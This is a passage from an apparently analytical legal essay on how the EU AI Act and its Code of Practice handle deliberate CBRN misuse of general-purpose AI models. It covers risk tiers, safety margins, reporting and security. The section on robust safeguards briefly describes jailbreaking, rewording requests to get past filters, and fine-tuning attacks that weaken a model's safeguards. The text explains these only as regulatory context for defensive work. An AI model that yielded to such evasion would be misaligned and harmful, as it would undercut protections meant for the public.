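The definition of a serious incident, which matters for the provider's reporting duty, also fits deliberate misuse. Article 3(49) covers "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or another listed harm. The word "incident" would be redundant if the definition always required a malfunction. If an attacker kills people with working help from a chatbot, the chatbot has contributed indirectly to the deaths even though it did not malfunction.

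### Recital 110 and its legal weight

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page most clearly shows what the legislators intended. The recital lists risks that need attention, beginning with "potential intentional misuse" and unintended problems of control. It then lists CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", including for developing, acquiring or using weapons. It also mentions that someone could remove a model's guardrails.

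The CBRN item in that list covers deliberate misuse, even though intentional misuse is also listed separately. Its wording refers to barriers to entry and weapons development, and both involve people who are acting deliberately.

A recital has no binding force by itself but guides the interpretation of the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act. A court can therefore use a recital to choose between two possible meanings of an article, but not to override its wording.

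The articles would probably be enough to cover deliberate CBRN misuse without recital 110, because a CBRN attack has serious effects on public health and public security, effects of that kind are foreseeable, and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from anyone's use. Without the recital, however, a provider could argue more strongly that "reasonably foreseeable" is a product-law term that traditionally excludes criminal misuse, and that a law built on product-safety principles should keep the traditional meaning unless the legislators clearly departed from it. Recital 110 weakens this argument because it is evidence that they did depart from it.

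The Act's text, the recital and the Code agree that deliberate CBRN misuse is covered, which leaves less room for dispute than on most questions in Chapter V. The law is still new, and Christoph Winter, general editor of a scholarly commentary on the Act's general-purpose AI provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

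*Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, nevertheless rates the Act's coverage of this risk as poor. It divides malicious uses of AI into nine categories and finds extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. Biological and chemical threats are among four categories that the Act doesn't cover directly, because only its general duties on risk management and incident reporting apply to them. The institute sees the international conventions against these weapons as the main safeguard. It attributes the gap largely to a deliberate choice by legislators to avoid double regulation, since such attacks were already crimes.

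The Act's general duties can cover CBRN weapons even though, as the institute correctly notes, no article singles them out. In the same way, a law that requires employers to prevent falls applies to ladders whether or not it mentions them. Recital 110 does mention CBRN risks, so their inclusion is deliberate. The conventions and criminal law don't replace Article 55, because they don't require a company to test its model. The institute itself points out that prosecution is a weak deterrent because AI makes malicious acts easier.

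It also describes the duties of systemic-risk providers as depending on "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But Article 55 doesn't use that term, which Article 3(13) defines for AI systems. If the duties did depend on it, the old dispute over criminal users would arise again.

### Where the wording came from

The Act contains two concepts of foreseeability because lawmakers wrote it in two stages. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, covered AI systems. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a framework built around systems in their context of use, with their providers as the main accountable parties. A general chatbot with no high-risk purpose fitted badly into that design, even if criminals could misuse it.

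ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the text. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) recounts how the negotiations turned to what were then called "foundation models" or "frontier models". The legislators eventually settled on "general-purpose AI models" and added systemic risk late in the negotiations. CERRE describes the result as a parallel regime. The institutions reached political agreement in December 2023.

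Despite this haste, the drafters very likely had deliberate misuse in mind, because the same late additions include a recital that names it. In some other parts of the drafting, the haste may mean that nobody thought about the difference between foreseeable misuse and foreseeable effects.

Recital 110 attributes its list of risks to "international approaches" without identifying them. Its wording suggests two sources, both from the weeks before the December agreement. The phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The passages on CBRN barriers, offensive cyber capabilities, self-replicating models and chain reactions closely follow a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries had issued a few days earlier as part of their Hiroshima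 process. Neither text was binding, but the EU legislators took over their list of dangers and attached it to a legal duty.

### How the duty differs from product-safety law

| | EU product-safety law | Chapter V of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | The hazards of a product in normal and foreseeable use | The capabilities of a model and the serious effects they could have |
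| Role of intended purpose | Starting point of the analysis | None in the definition of systemic risk or in Article 55 |
| Whose conduct counts | Ordinary users and, for connected products, intruders | Anyone who uses the model, including people who intend harm |
| Who might suffer the harm | Mainly users and people near the product | The public, including people who have never used the model |
| When the duty applies | Mainly before sale, with monitoring and correction afterwards | During development, before release and throughout the model's life |

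The entry on timing needs a qualification. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development, but Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The two provisions are consistent if a company that places a model on the market must also have addressed the risks that arose while building it, while an experimental model that is never placed on the market is exempt. Under Recital 114, providers should carry out the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and then assess the model continuously.

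The Act keeps much of older product-safety law. The duties fall on whoever places the model on the market, which means making it available there for the first time (Article 3(9)) in the course of a commercial activity (Article 3(10)). Recital 114 calls for post-market monitoring, a familiar duty for manufacturers, and for appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. It also makes clear that the duties apply even if the provider sells the model only as part of a system or product.

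Withdrawal and recall come from product law too. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists recalls of models among the enforcement actions open to the Commission since August 2026, although Articles 3(16) and 3(17) define the two terms only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can in effect recall it by switching off access, but no comparable step exists for copies that other people have already downloaded.

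### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Carey accepts that general-purpose AI needs regulation but doubts that systemic risk is a suitable concept for it. He argues that the legislators did not know what harm these models would cause, so they wrote their uncertainty into the law and left others to supply the content. Neither the changing standard for high-impact capabilities nor the compute threshold identifies any particular danger. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey calls such provisions empty formulas, which give the impression that something is happening while the real decisions have yet to be made.

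He borrows two other scholars' example of what can go wrong when law depends on unsettled science. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the premise that stocks would recover if small fish escaped. Scientists later questioned the policy because catching the large fish removed the genes most likely to produce large fish in future.

Theodoros Karathanasis, whose paper is the subject of Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, criticises the drafting of Article 3(65). He considers some of its terms unclear or redundant, including the pair "high-impact" and "significant impact", which could confuse readers about where the risk comes from and how far it extends.

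These criticisms are fair in borderline cases. A provider may struggle to decide, for example, whether a slow decline of trust in the news is a systemic risk. The criticisms matter much less for CBRN, since an attack with mass casualties harms public health and public security on any reading. The terms that Karathanasis criticises are also distinct here, because "high-impact" describes what the model can do and "significant impact" describes what would happen to the Union market. How much a provider must do remains open. The fishing example is apt on that question, because evidence about how far models help attackers can change, and a safeguard that looks sensible today may turn out to be aimed at the wrong step.

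Carey's second complaint is that the companies that create the risk also fill the gaps, because they carry out the assessments and help draft the Code. He fears that they will concentrate on whatever they can measure. Signatories can't leave CBRN risk out, because the Code makes it one of four risks that they must all assess. But they set their own criteria for when the risk is acceptable, so Carey's concern about self-regulation still partly applies.

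He also sees a gap between models and systems. A minimal-risk chatbot may carry few duties even though it is built on a systemic-risk model and people encounter that model's dangers through it. Samwald and colleagues partly address this, since the Code has model providers take account of the software into which others may integrate the model, but only as far as that software is reasonably foreseeable.

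### Can a single attack be "propagated at scale"?

Article 3(65) requires that a systemic risk can be propagated at scale across the value chain. An attack happens in one place, and its victims aren't part of any value chain. A provider could therefore argue that CBRN attacks, however terrible, are not a systemic risk.

One reply is that the risk spreads even if only one person ever misuses the model. A provider may supply the same model to hundreds of businesses, each of which builds it into its own product. If the model can help with a weapon, anyone who uses one of those products may be able to get that help.

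The grammar of the definition permits this reading but doesn't require it, and the Code's drafters seem to have preferred another. Under their appendix on the nature of systemic risks, the *impact* must be capable of spreading, which fits an infectious disease better than a chemical release confined to one building. But they also list CBRN among the specified systemic risks, and they treat "asymmetric impact" as a typical feature of systemic risk, meaning that a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. So they clearly did not think that a systemic risk needs many attackers. Other features on their list are speed, cascading effects and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

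Recital 110 supports the view that a single event can be enough to count as a systemic risk. The last risk it lists is that "a particular event" could set off a chain reaction with effects on an entire city, an entire field of activity or an entire community.

The objection has some force for small attacks. If a model could only help someone injure a handful of people, it would be hard to call the risk systemic. But providers assess models before anyone knows how large an attack would be, and a capability that helps with a small attack may help with a large one. Providers therefore need to do the assessment to establish how large the harm could be.

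### Have extreme risks displaced fundamental rights?

Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside public health and public security without ranking them. Carey argues that the third draft of the Code introduced a ranking, because it required signatories to consider selected systemic risks but put risks to fundamental rights in a separate list "for potential consideration". He sees this as the predictable result of leaving the choice to technical experts, since a test of a model's knowledge of chemistry is easier to design than a test of its effect on equality.

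The final Code gives fundamental rights a stronger position than before, but still a weaker one than CBRN risks. When signatories identify systemic risks, they must now consider risks to fundamental rights as one of five types, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A signatory may still conclude that none of these risks is systemic for its model, but it must always carry out the full analysis for CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

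This complaint about the Code is reasonable, but it isn't an argument against assessing CBRN misuse. A provider can test a model both for help with weapons and for discrimination, and dropping the weapons test would do nothing for people harmed by discrimination. Protection against mass killing is also a matter of fundamental rights, since the EU Charter begins its list of rights with dignity and the right to life. The real conflict is over limited staff, time and regulators' attention, more of which the Code steers towards the four specified risks.

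Elcano finds the Act thorough on state surveillance and thin on bioweapons, which is almost the reverse of Carey's complaint. They disagree partly because they looked at different documents. Elcano assessed the Act, which devotes many detailed provisions on AI systems to protecting individuals. Carey criticises the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most capable models and gives extreme risks the most space.

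### Should a company answer for someone else's crime?

For many readers, the most natural objection will be that punishing the company seems to target the wrong party. The customer who plans an attack has made a free choice, broken the law and probably deceived the company.

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate the risk of an attack, but doesn't make it responsible for the attack itself. A company that tests its model carefully and adopts adequate safeguards has complied even if a determined attacker still succeeds, while one that never assesses its model has broken the law whether or not an attack happens.

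EU rules on money laundering treat banks in a similar way. A bank must check who its customers are and report suspicious transactions. An authority can penalise it for neglecting these duties without finding that it committed the drug offences that produced the money. The rules exist because the bank sees transactions that the police don't, and can refuse them. A provider that runs a model on its own computers is in a comparable position with the requests it receives.

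The distinction also affects which excuses a provider can rely on. Elcano reports that OpenAI, in court proceedings over the use of ChatGPT for self-harm, has attributed what happened to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use and/or improper use". Such an argument may succeed in a claim for damages, where a court has to decide who caused a particular injury, but it doesn't show that the provider assessed and reduced the risk of such use beforehand, as Article 55 requires. A ban in the terms of service is at most one safeguard, and a weak one against someone prepared to commit mass murder.

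Fear of blame could also discourage providers from reporting incidents, so the Code has signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That statement doesn't bind a court hearing a claim from victims.

Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" risk, which doesn't mean eliminate it, and under the Code the effort should be proportionate to the risk. These limits matter to critics who may worry that the duty is endless, because a company could always do more to stop criminals. Samwald and colleagues also warn against crude restrictions and encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", since a model that refused every question about disease would fail many doctors and students. How far a provider must go is still a matter of judgement, as it is for a bank, and can reasonably depend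 on how much control the provider has.

A breach of a regulatory duty may help to prove liability, though the two are separate. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, a court must presume a product defective if the claimant shows that it doesn't comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the damage in question. Victims of an attack could argue that Article 55 is such a requirement and that the provider didn't comply with it. The provider would reply that Article 55 governs how a company manages risk across the Union and doesn't set a safety standard for an individual product. Even if the victims won that point, they would have to show that the defect caused their injuries, which may be difficult when the attacker could also draw on books, colleagues and other models.

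## What must a provider do about CBRN risk under the Code of Practice?

A provider that signs the Code of Practice agrees to work out how its model could contribute to a CBRN attack, decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office. Commitments 1 to 7 of the Safety and Security chapter set out these steps in detail, but each provider decides how much risk is acceptable.

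### What counts as CBRN risk

Appendix 1.4 of the Code (Samwald et al.) covers risks from "enabling" CBRN attacks or accidents. A model could do this by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they achieve. It could help at any stage, from designing a weapon or material to releasing, distributing and using it.

Lower barriers matter most for people who couldn't carry out an attack without help, such as someone with a grievance and little scientific training, while greater impact matters most for skilled groups that could attack anyway but would cause less harm without the model. A provider that tested only whether its model helps beginners would miss the skilled groups. Providers can't treat either effect as optional, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum a term requires.

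The word "significantly" excludes trivial help, such as repeating a fact from a school textbook. The Code doesn't define the word, so the provider must judge how much help is significant and be ready to defend that judgement.

The list also includes accidents. For example, a legitimate laboratory might follow a model's confidently worded but wrong safety advice. A filter that blocks malicious requests would not prevent this, because the laboratory has no malicious intent.

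Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including CBRN capabilities. It also lists long-term planning, tool use and the ability to handle images as well as text, all of which could make a model more useful to an attacker. Appendix 1.3.3 adds factors that depend on the model's surroundings, including how many people use it, how easily someone could remove its guardrails, and the "offence-defence balance", which includes the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

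A provider can't control the number, capacity or motivation of malicious actors, but each affects the risk. The number influences how many attacks people attempt. Capacity affects how likely an attempt is to succeed without the model, and how well the actors can use the model's answers. Motivation affects how long they keep trying after a refusal or a failure. The balance between attack and defence also depends on defenders. For instance, good disease surveillance can reduce the harm from an outbreak.

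### How the definition changed during drafting

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law-firm summary on Mondaq, describes the CBRN entry as covering risks from "dual-use science" that enables people to develop and use weapons. Dual-use science is research with both peaceful and harmful applications, which includes much of ordinary biology and chemistry, so the phrase gave providers little idea of what to look for.

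The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* referred instead to the risk of enabling weapons attacks. It gave lower barriers for malicious actors as an example and noted that the entry was "without prejudice to legitimate scientific research". It also listed the "willingness of bad actors" as a source of risk, wording that later became the "motivation of malicious actors".

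The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* extended the CBRN entry from weapons attacks to "attacks or accidents". It also added greater impact alongside lower barriers and made both part of the required minimum. The second draft had included lower barriers only as an example. The third draft also removed the entry's note on legitimate research.

The final text is broader because it adds release and distribution to the stages at which a model might help, and covers "materials" as well as weapons. The second change matters because a person can do harm with a toxic or radioactive substance without building a weapon. The text is also narrower in one way, because an increase in impact now has to be significant.

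Some organisations doubted that CBRN belonged near the top of the list. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that providers would prioritise whatever risks the Code named. It thought the list focused too much on severe risks whose likelihood, or even definition, was unclear for lack of evidence, and wanted the drafters to favour more immediate and better evidenced risks to fundamental rights. The drafters instead removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the main list between the second and third drafts. The European Commission explained in the third draft that other laws dealt better with some of the risks left out.

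CDT's point about limited evidence is a better argument against burdensome restrictions than against testing, and the Code requires such restrictions only if the provider finds the risk unacceptable without them. The final text also refers to the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data.

### Writing the rules before judging the model

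Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it will assess and mitigate systemic risks across its models. The Framework must set out the systemic risk tiers, the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and an estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. Safeguards take time to build, so the estimate helps the company start work on them before it needs them.

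The signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. This makes it harder for the signatory to fit its rules to a finished model's test results, though it can still revise the rules later. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

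METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what such a document could look like. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and released it for anyone to use. It draws mainly on the Code, but METR warns that it may not comply fully.

With the Framework in place, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds mitigations and starts again. It must complete the full process before placing the model on the market, and repeat it after certain later changes. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen beforehand, such as a given amount of training compute or a decision to give more people access.

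### Identifying the risk and describing scenarios

For most risks, the signatory compiles a list, examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Measure 2.1 adds CBRN and the other specified systemic risks automatically. A signatory therefore can't skip the CBRN analysis by arguing that its model is a coding assistant, though it may conclude from the analysis that the risk is low.

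Measure 2.2 then requires the provider to develop scenarios describing how the risk might become real. One might involve a small group with some university science but no experience of weapons, who use a chatbot for several months to plan an attack and solve problems as they arise. Another might involve an expert with access to a laboratory who wants to make an attack more severe. A useful scenario shows what the attackers can already do, where the model could help them and what harm might follow.

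The Code lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are "appropriate". One scenario would rarely be enough for all four kinds of CBRN attack, because the obstacles and the possible harm differ. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a chatbot can't supply. Lack of knowledge and skill may matter more in some biological cases. An infectious disease can also spread far beyond the place of the attack.

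### Turning a scenario into an estimate

Commitment 3 covers risk analysis. The signatory gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as scientific literature, records of past incidents, expert interviews and evidence of what competing models can do. It also tests the model itself, using methods ranging from sets of questions to studies of human uplift. It uses both kinds of evidence for risk modelling, tracing the pathways from the model to the harm, and then estimates the harm's probability and severity.

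The following example uses invented figures and doesn't estimate any real danger. Suppose that people make 20 attempts at one kind of attack over a certain period. Each attempt must get through four stages, and the chances of passing them without the model are 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is then:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%

If the model raises the chance of passing the second stage from 20% to 60% and changes nothing else, the chance of success for the whole attempt rises to 3%. Over 20 attempts, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.6. An expected number of 0.2 means that, on average, there is one successful attack in every five such periods.

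Calculating stage by stage shows why a provider should look at the whole pathway. If the model raised the chances at both 20% stages to 30%, each increase would look modest, but the overall chance would more than double, to 2.25%. If attackers had no chance of passing one stage and the model didn't help with it, the overall chance would stay at zero however much the model helped with the other stages.

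A model can also change how much harm each successful attack does. If each success harmed 1,000 people, the increase in successful attacks alone would raise the expected number of people harmed from 200 to 600. If the model also doubled the harm from each success, the expected number would be 1,200. A provider that measured only how often attacks succeed would miss half of that harm.

The Code doesn't require calculations like these. Under Measure 3.4, an estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable because CBRN attacks are rare and past cases give a poor idea of how often people will try. But verbal ratings, like precise numbers, can obscure how uncertain an estimate is. If a company rates an attack "unlikely" without explaining whether it means a chance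 of 1% or 20%, the AI Office can hardly check the rating.

The analysis continues after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor the model, for example by collecting information about breaches of its use restrictions, and to give independent evaluators free access to it. These evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how evidence of actual use can complement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a report from a civil-society project on digital policy.

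### Measurable tiers

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory must define systemic risk tiers for CBRN. It may use different criteria for some other systemic risks if tiers aren't suitable, but not for the four specified risks, which include CBRN.

The tiers must be measurable, and their definitions must refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't yet reached. An invented set could look like this:

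- Tier 1: the model gives attackers no more help than ordinary reference works.
- Tier 2: with the model, people with basic scientific training complete far more stages of a simulated attack than a similar group without it.
- Tier 3: the model helps experts achieve a greater impact than they could with any other available tool.

To make these tiers measurable, the provider would have to replace "far more" with a test result, such as a specific difference between the two groups. If its model had reached Tier 2, the provider would satisfy the rule because the model had not yet reached Tier 3. If a later model reached Tier 3, the provider would need to define a Tier 4.

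A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier, but it needs the safeguards its Framework assigns to that tier and must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In the stricter third draft, the European Commission wanted at least one tier at which the risk counted as *unacceptable*, particularly without suitable mitigations. The final text requires only a tier that the model hasn't reached, and a company could decide that even the risk at that tier would be acceptable with enough safeguards.

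In the final text, a provider must include capabilities in the definition of each tier and may add a risk estimate. The third draft let providers define tiers purely by outcomes, such as expected harm. Under the final text, the provider in the example therefore couldn't use "more than 0.5 expected attacks" as the whole definition of a tier. Requiring capabilities makes sense because a provider can test them before release, whereas the number of attacks also depends on how many people decide to try.

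### The safety margin

A provider doesn't have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards. Suppose, in the same invented example, that refusals, filters and account checks return 80% of the 20 attempts to the unaided success rate. Sixteen attempts then have a 1% chance of success and four have a 3% chance:

(16 × 0.01) + (4 × 0.03) = 0.28 expected successes

If the safeguards work for only half of the attempts, the result is 0.4. The last column of the table assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

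| Situation | Expected successes | Added by the model | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.20 | – | 18% |
| Model without safeguards | 0.60 | 0.40 | 46% |
| Safeguards work for 80% of attempts | 0.28 | 0.08 | 25% |
| Safeguards work for 50% of attempts | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |

The drop from 80% to 50% multiplies the risk that the model adds by two and a half, from 0.08 to 0.20. Suppose the company had decided to accept no more than 0.1 added successes. It would release the model if it believed the 80% figure and hold it back if it believed the 50% figure. To stay within the limit, the safeguards must work for at least 75% of attempts, so a test result of 80% leaves a margin of only five percentage points.

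The safety margin in Measure 4.1 is meant to provide that room. A company could insist that its safeguards perform well above 75% in tests, or it could aim for a figure well below 0.1. In setting the margin, it must take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- Safeguards may fail in use. Attackers might find a way around them that the company's testers missed, which could turn 80% into 50%.
- The assessment may be wrong. If the model really raises the success rate to 4% instead of 3%, the added risk is 0.12 even when the safeguards work for 80% of attempts.
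- The sources of risk may change. If 30 people try instead of 20, the added risk is again 0.12.

Each of these errors alone would take the company over its limit, and they could also occur together.

The limit of 0.1 is invented, like the rest of the example, because the Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It also doesn't specify the size of the margin, only that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The Code doesn't directly settle whether a provider should judge the total of 0.28 or the added 0.08. Judging the added 0.08 fits the text better, since the Code repeatedly refers to risks "stemming from the model" and attackers would have caused the first 0.2 without the model.

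### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop a model further, release it or use it itself only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must add mitigations and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may also have to withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market.

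Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a competitor releases an unsafe model. The reasoning is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's. In the example, if a rival's unprotected model had already raised the success rate to 3%, a second unprotected model would barely raise it further.

The calculation is correct in isolation, but it is a risky basis for a rule. Two companies could each cite the other's model to justify dropping their own safeguards. If one later fixed or withdrew its model, the other's model would become the attackers' best option. CADE reports that, at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

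Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition, so a company that wanted to rely on a marginal-risk clause would have to include it in its criteria for acceptable risk and justify those criteria like any others. The AI Office appears to allow this in principle, which is more lenient than the wording of Measure 4.2 might suggest.

### Safeguards that withstand attack

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they must keep working when someone tries to defeat them. The Code mentions jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to weaken its safeguards.

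A filter that blocks 99% of obvious requests may therefore be much less effective against a person who rewords a request fifty times. People planning a mass killing are more likely than most to be that persistent, so a provider that tested its filter only on single, direct requests would overestimate its protection. The provider in the example should measure how its safeguards perform against people trying to get past them and use that figure in its estimate.

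Measure 5.1 gives examples of mitigations, none of which is compulsory. A provider could remove harmful material from the training data, monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users. Combining these methods is sensible because they fail in different ways. For instance, if a user gets past the model's refusal training, an output filter can still block the response, and monitoring may reveal repeated attempts that look harmless one at a time.

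Vetting is especially useful for legitimate specialists. A vaccine researcher may need detailed answers that a provider wouldn't want to give an anonymous user. If the provider can check who she is and where she works, it can keep strong filters for everyone else without making the model useless to her. The EU already takes a similar approach to explosives precursors.

Which safeguards are appropriate also depends on how the provider distributes the model, because filters and account checks protect only a service that the provider runs itself.

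### Protecting the parameters from theft

If a thief published the parameters and all 20 attackers in the example used the unprotected copy, the expected number of successes would go back to 0.6, however good the filters on the official service were.

Commitment 6 therefore has signatories set a "Security Goal" that identifies whom they are defending against. It must include non-state external threats, insiders and any other threat actors the company expects. The glossary describes the outside group in unusually concrete terms:

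- It has roughly the ability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- It spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation.
- It has major cyberattack infrastructure already, but no existing access to the company.

The description gives the provider a specific attacker to test its defences against. The standard is high compared with ordinary crime, since few criminals have a team of ten and a million euros. But the description doesn't cover a state intelligence service, which could spend far more and place people inside the company. The Code doesn't expressly require protection against states, but "other expected threat actors" can include them, and the security goal must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. A company whose model could give substantial help with a weapon would struggle to explain why it had not considered states at all.

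Appendix 4 lists the protective measures. For unreleased model parameters, they include a register of every stored copy, strong encryption, access limits and physical controls at data centres. Measures against insiders include background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access. A signatory may replace many of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and may phase in protection as the model becomes more capable. It is exempt from these measures if anyone can already download a more capable model.

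### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the signatory must document its assessment in a Model Report and give the report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margin, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The provider in the example would have to disclose that it was relying on its safeguards to stop at least 75% of attempts from benefiting from the model. If an independent tester later found that the safeguards stopped only 50%, the provider would have to update the report. Without this requirement, a provider that learned an assumption had failed could decide that the assumption had never mattered.

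The report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full capabilities, so that the AI Office can see how much depends on the safeguards. A model that is acceptable only because its filters work needs more scrutiny than one that would be harmless without them. The provider must include all relevant test results and, for each relevant evaluation, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Random selection makes it harder for the provider to show only reassuring answers.

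For CBRN, some of this material would be dangerous to publish, but the AI Office normally receives it unredacted unless a national security law that binds the company requires redactions. Any public summary may leave out details if publishing them would weaken the safeguards, so outside researchers often can't check the central claims. The AI Office may be the only body outside the company that sees the whole argument.

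A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it has sent an interim report with the main justification. After release, the signatory must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something seriously undermines the justification. If the signatory plans a change that would have this effect, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

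The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. A provider can submit it and launch the model on the same day, so the Office may find a weakness only after the public has started using the model.

### Should providers set their own limits?

The provider decides what level of risk would prevent a release, even though it has the most to gain from releasing the model. It defines the tiers, chooses the size of the margin and judges whether the model passes. A provider under pressure from competitors could set its highest tier at a level it doesn't expect its models to reach for years. It could also revise the Framework when a model gets close to a tier, although it would have to record and explain the change.

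Other fields don't always leave this choice to the operator. The Dutch government, for example, set a limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of death that a hazardous plant may impose on people living nearby, and the plant's owner can't change it.

Earlier drafts of the Code came closer to a common standard. The second draft asked companies to define tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The third draft removed this wording, and the European Commission explains there that it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. This reason concerns consistency within the text and doesn't show that a common scale would be harmful or impossible. The third draft still asked for criteria that followed best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or guidance from the AI Office where available, but Measure 4.1 of the final Code doesn't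 repeat this.

The third draft also dropped numerical performance indicators and made the reporting commitments more precise instead, as the European Commission notes in the draft's opening pages. Little was lost by dropping the indicators. The second draft's indicator for risk tiers measured the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined and explained an unacceptable tier, so a company could have scored 100% with very permissive tiers.

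Supporters of the final approach can reply that a provider must explain to the AI Office why its tiers and margin make the risk acceptable, with evidence that the office can examine. Its Framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a provider whose CBRN tiers were far looser than everyone else's would struggle to meet that standard. Because the office receives unredacted documents from several providers, it can make comparisons that no single provider could. If it finds a justification inadequate, the provider can't defend itself merely by showing that it followed its own criteria.

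A fixed number would also be hard to apply consistently. The owner of a chemical plant can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable records of people attempting CBRN attacks with an AI model. If the Code limited added risk to 0.1 expected attacks, two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model just because one assumed 20 attempts and the other 30. The limit would look stricter than it was, and companies might put more effort into defending their assumptions than into improving their safeguards.

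This argument is a good objection to a limit on expected attacks but a much weaker one to common capability tiers. If one company treats an uplift study result as a warning and another treats the same result as harmless, a regulator can reasonably ask them to use the same threshold, even if nobody knows exactly how many attacks it would prevent. The Commission could move toward common tiers without rewriting the Code, which already requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance. That guidance could begin with CBRN, where every signatory must have tiers anyway.

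Until then, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough qualified people to challenge a company's reasoning. In a statement published online with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. To question one company's estimate of how well its filters resist attack, a specialist needs time to read the test results and probably a colleague who knows the relevant biology or chemistry.

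## How can anyone tell whether a model makes a CBRN attack easier?

Researchers usually give similar people the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. They can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that need some of the same knowledge or skill. In biology, such studies have found large gains on work done at a computer, but no clear gain on physical laboratory work with models from mid-2025. There is much less evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks.

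### Choosing the comparison

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with the other means available. Definitions vary, however. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad definition from RAND, an American research organisation, with a narrower one from the UK AI Safety Institute. RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the institute asks how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks.

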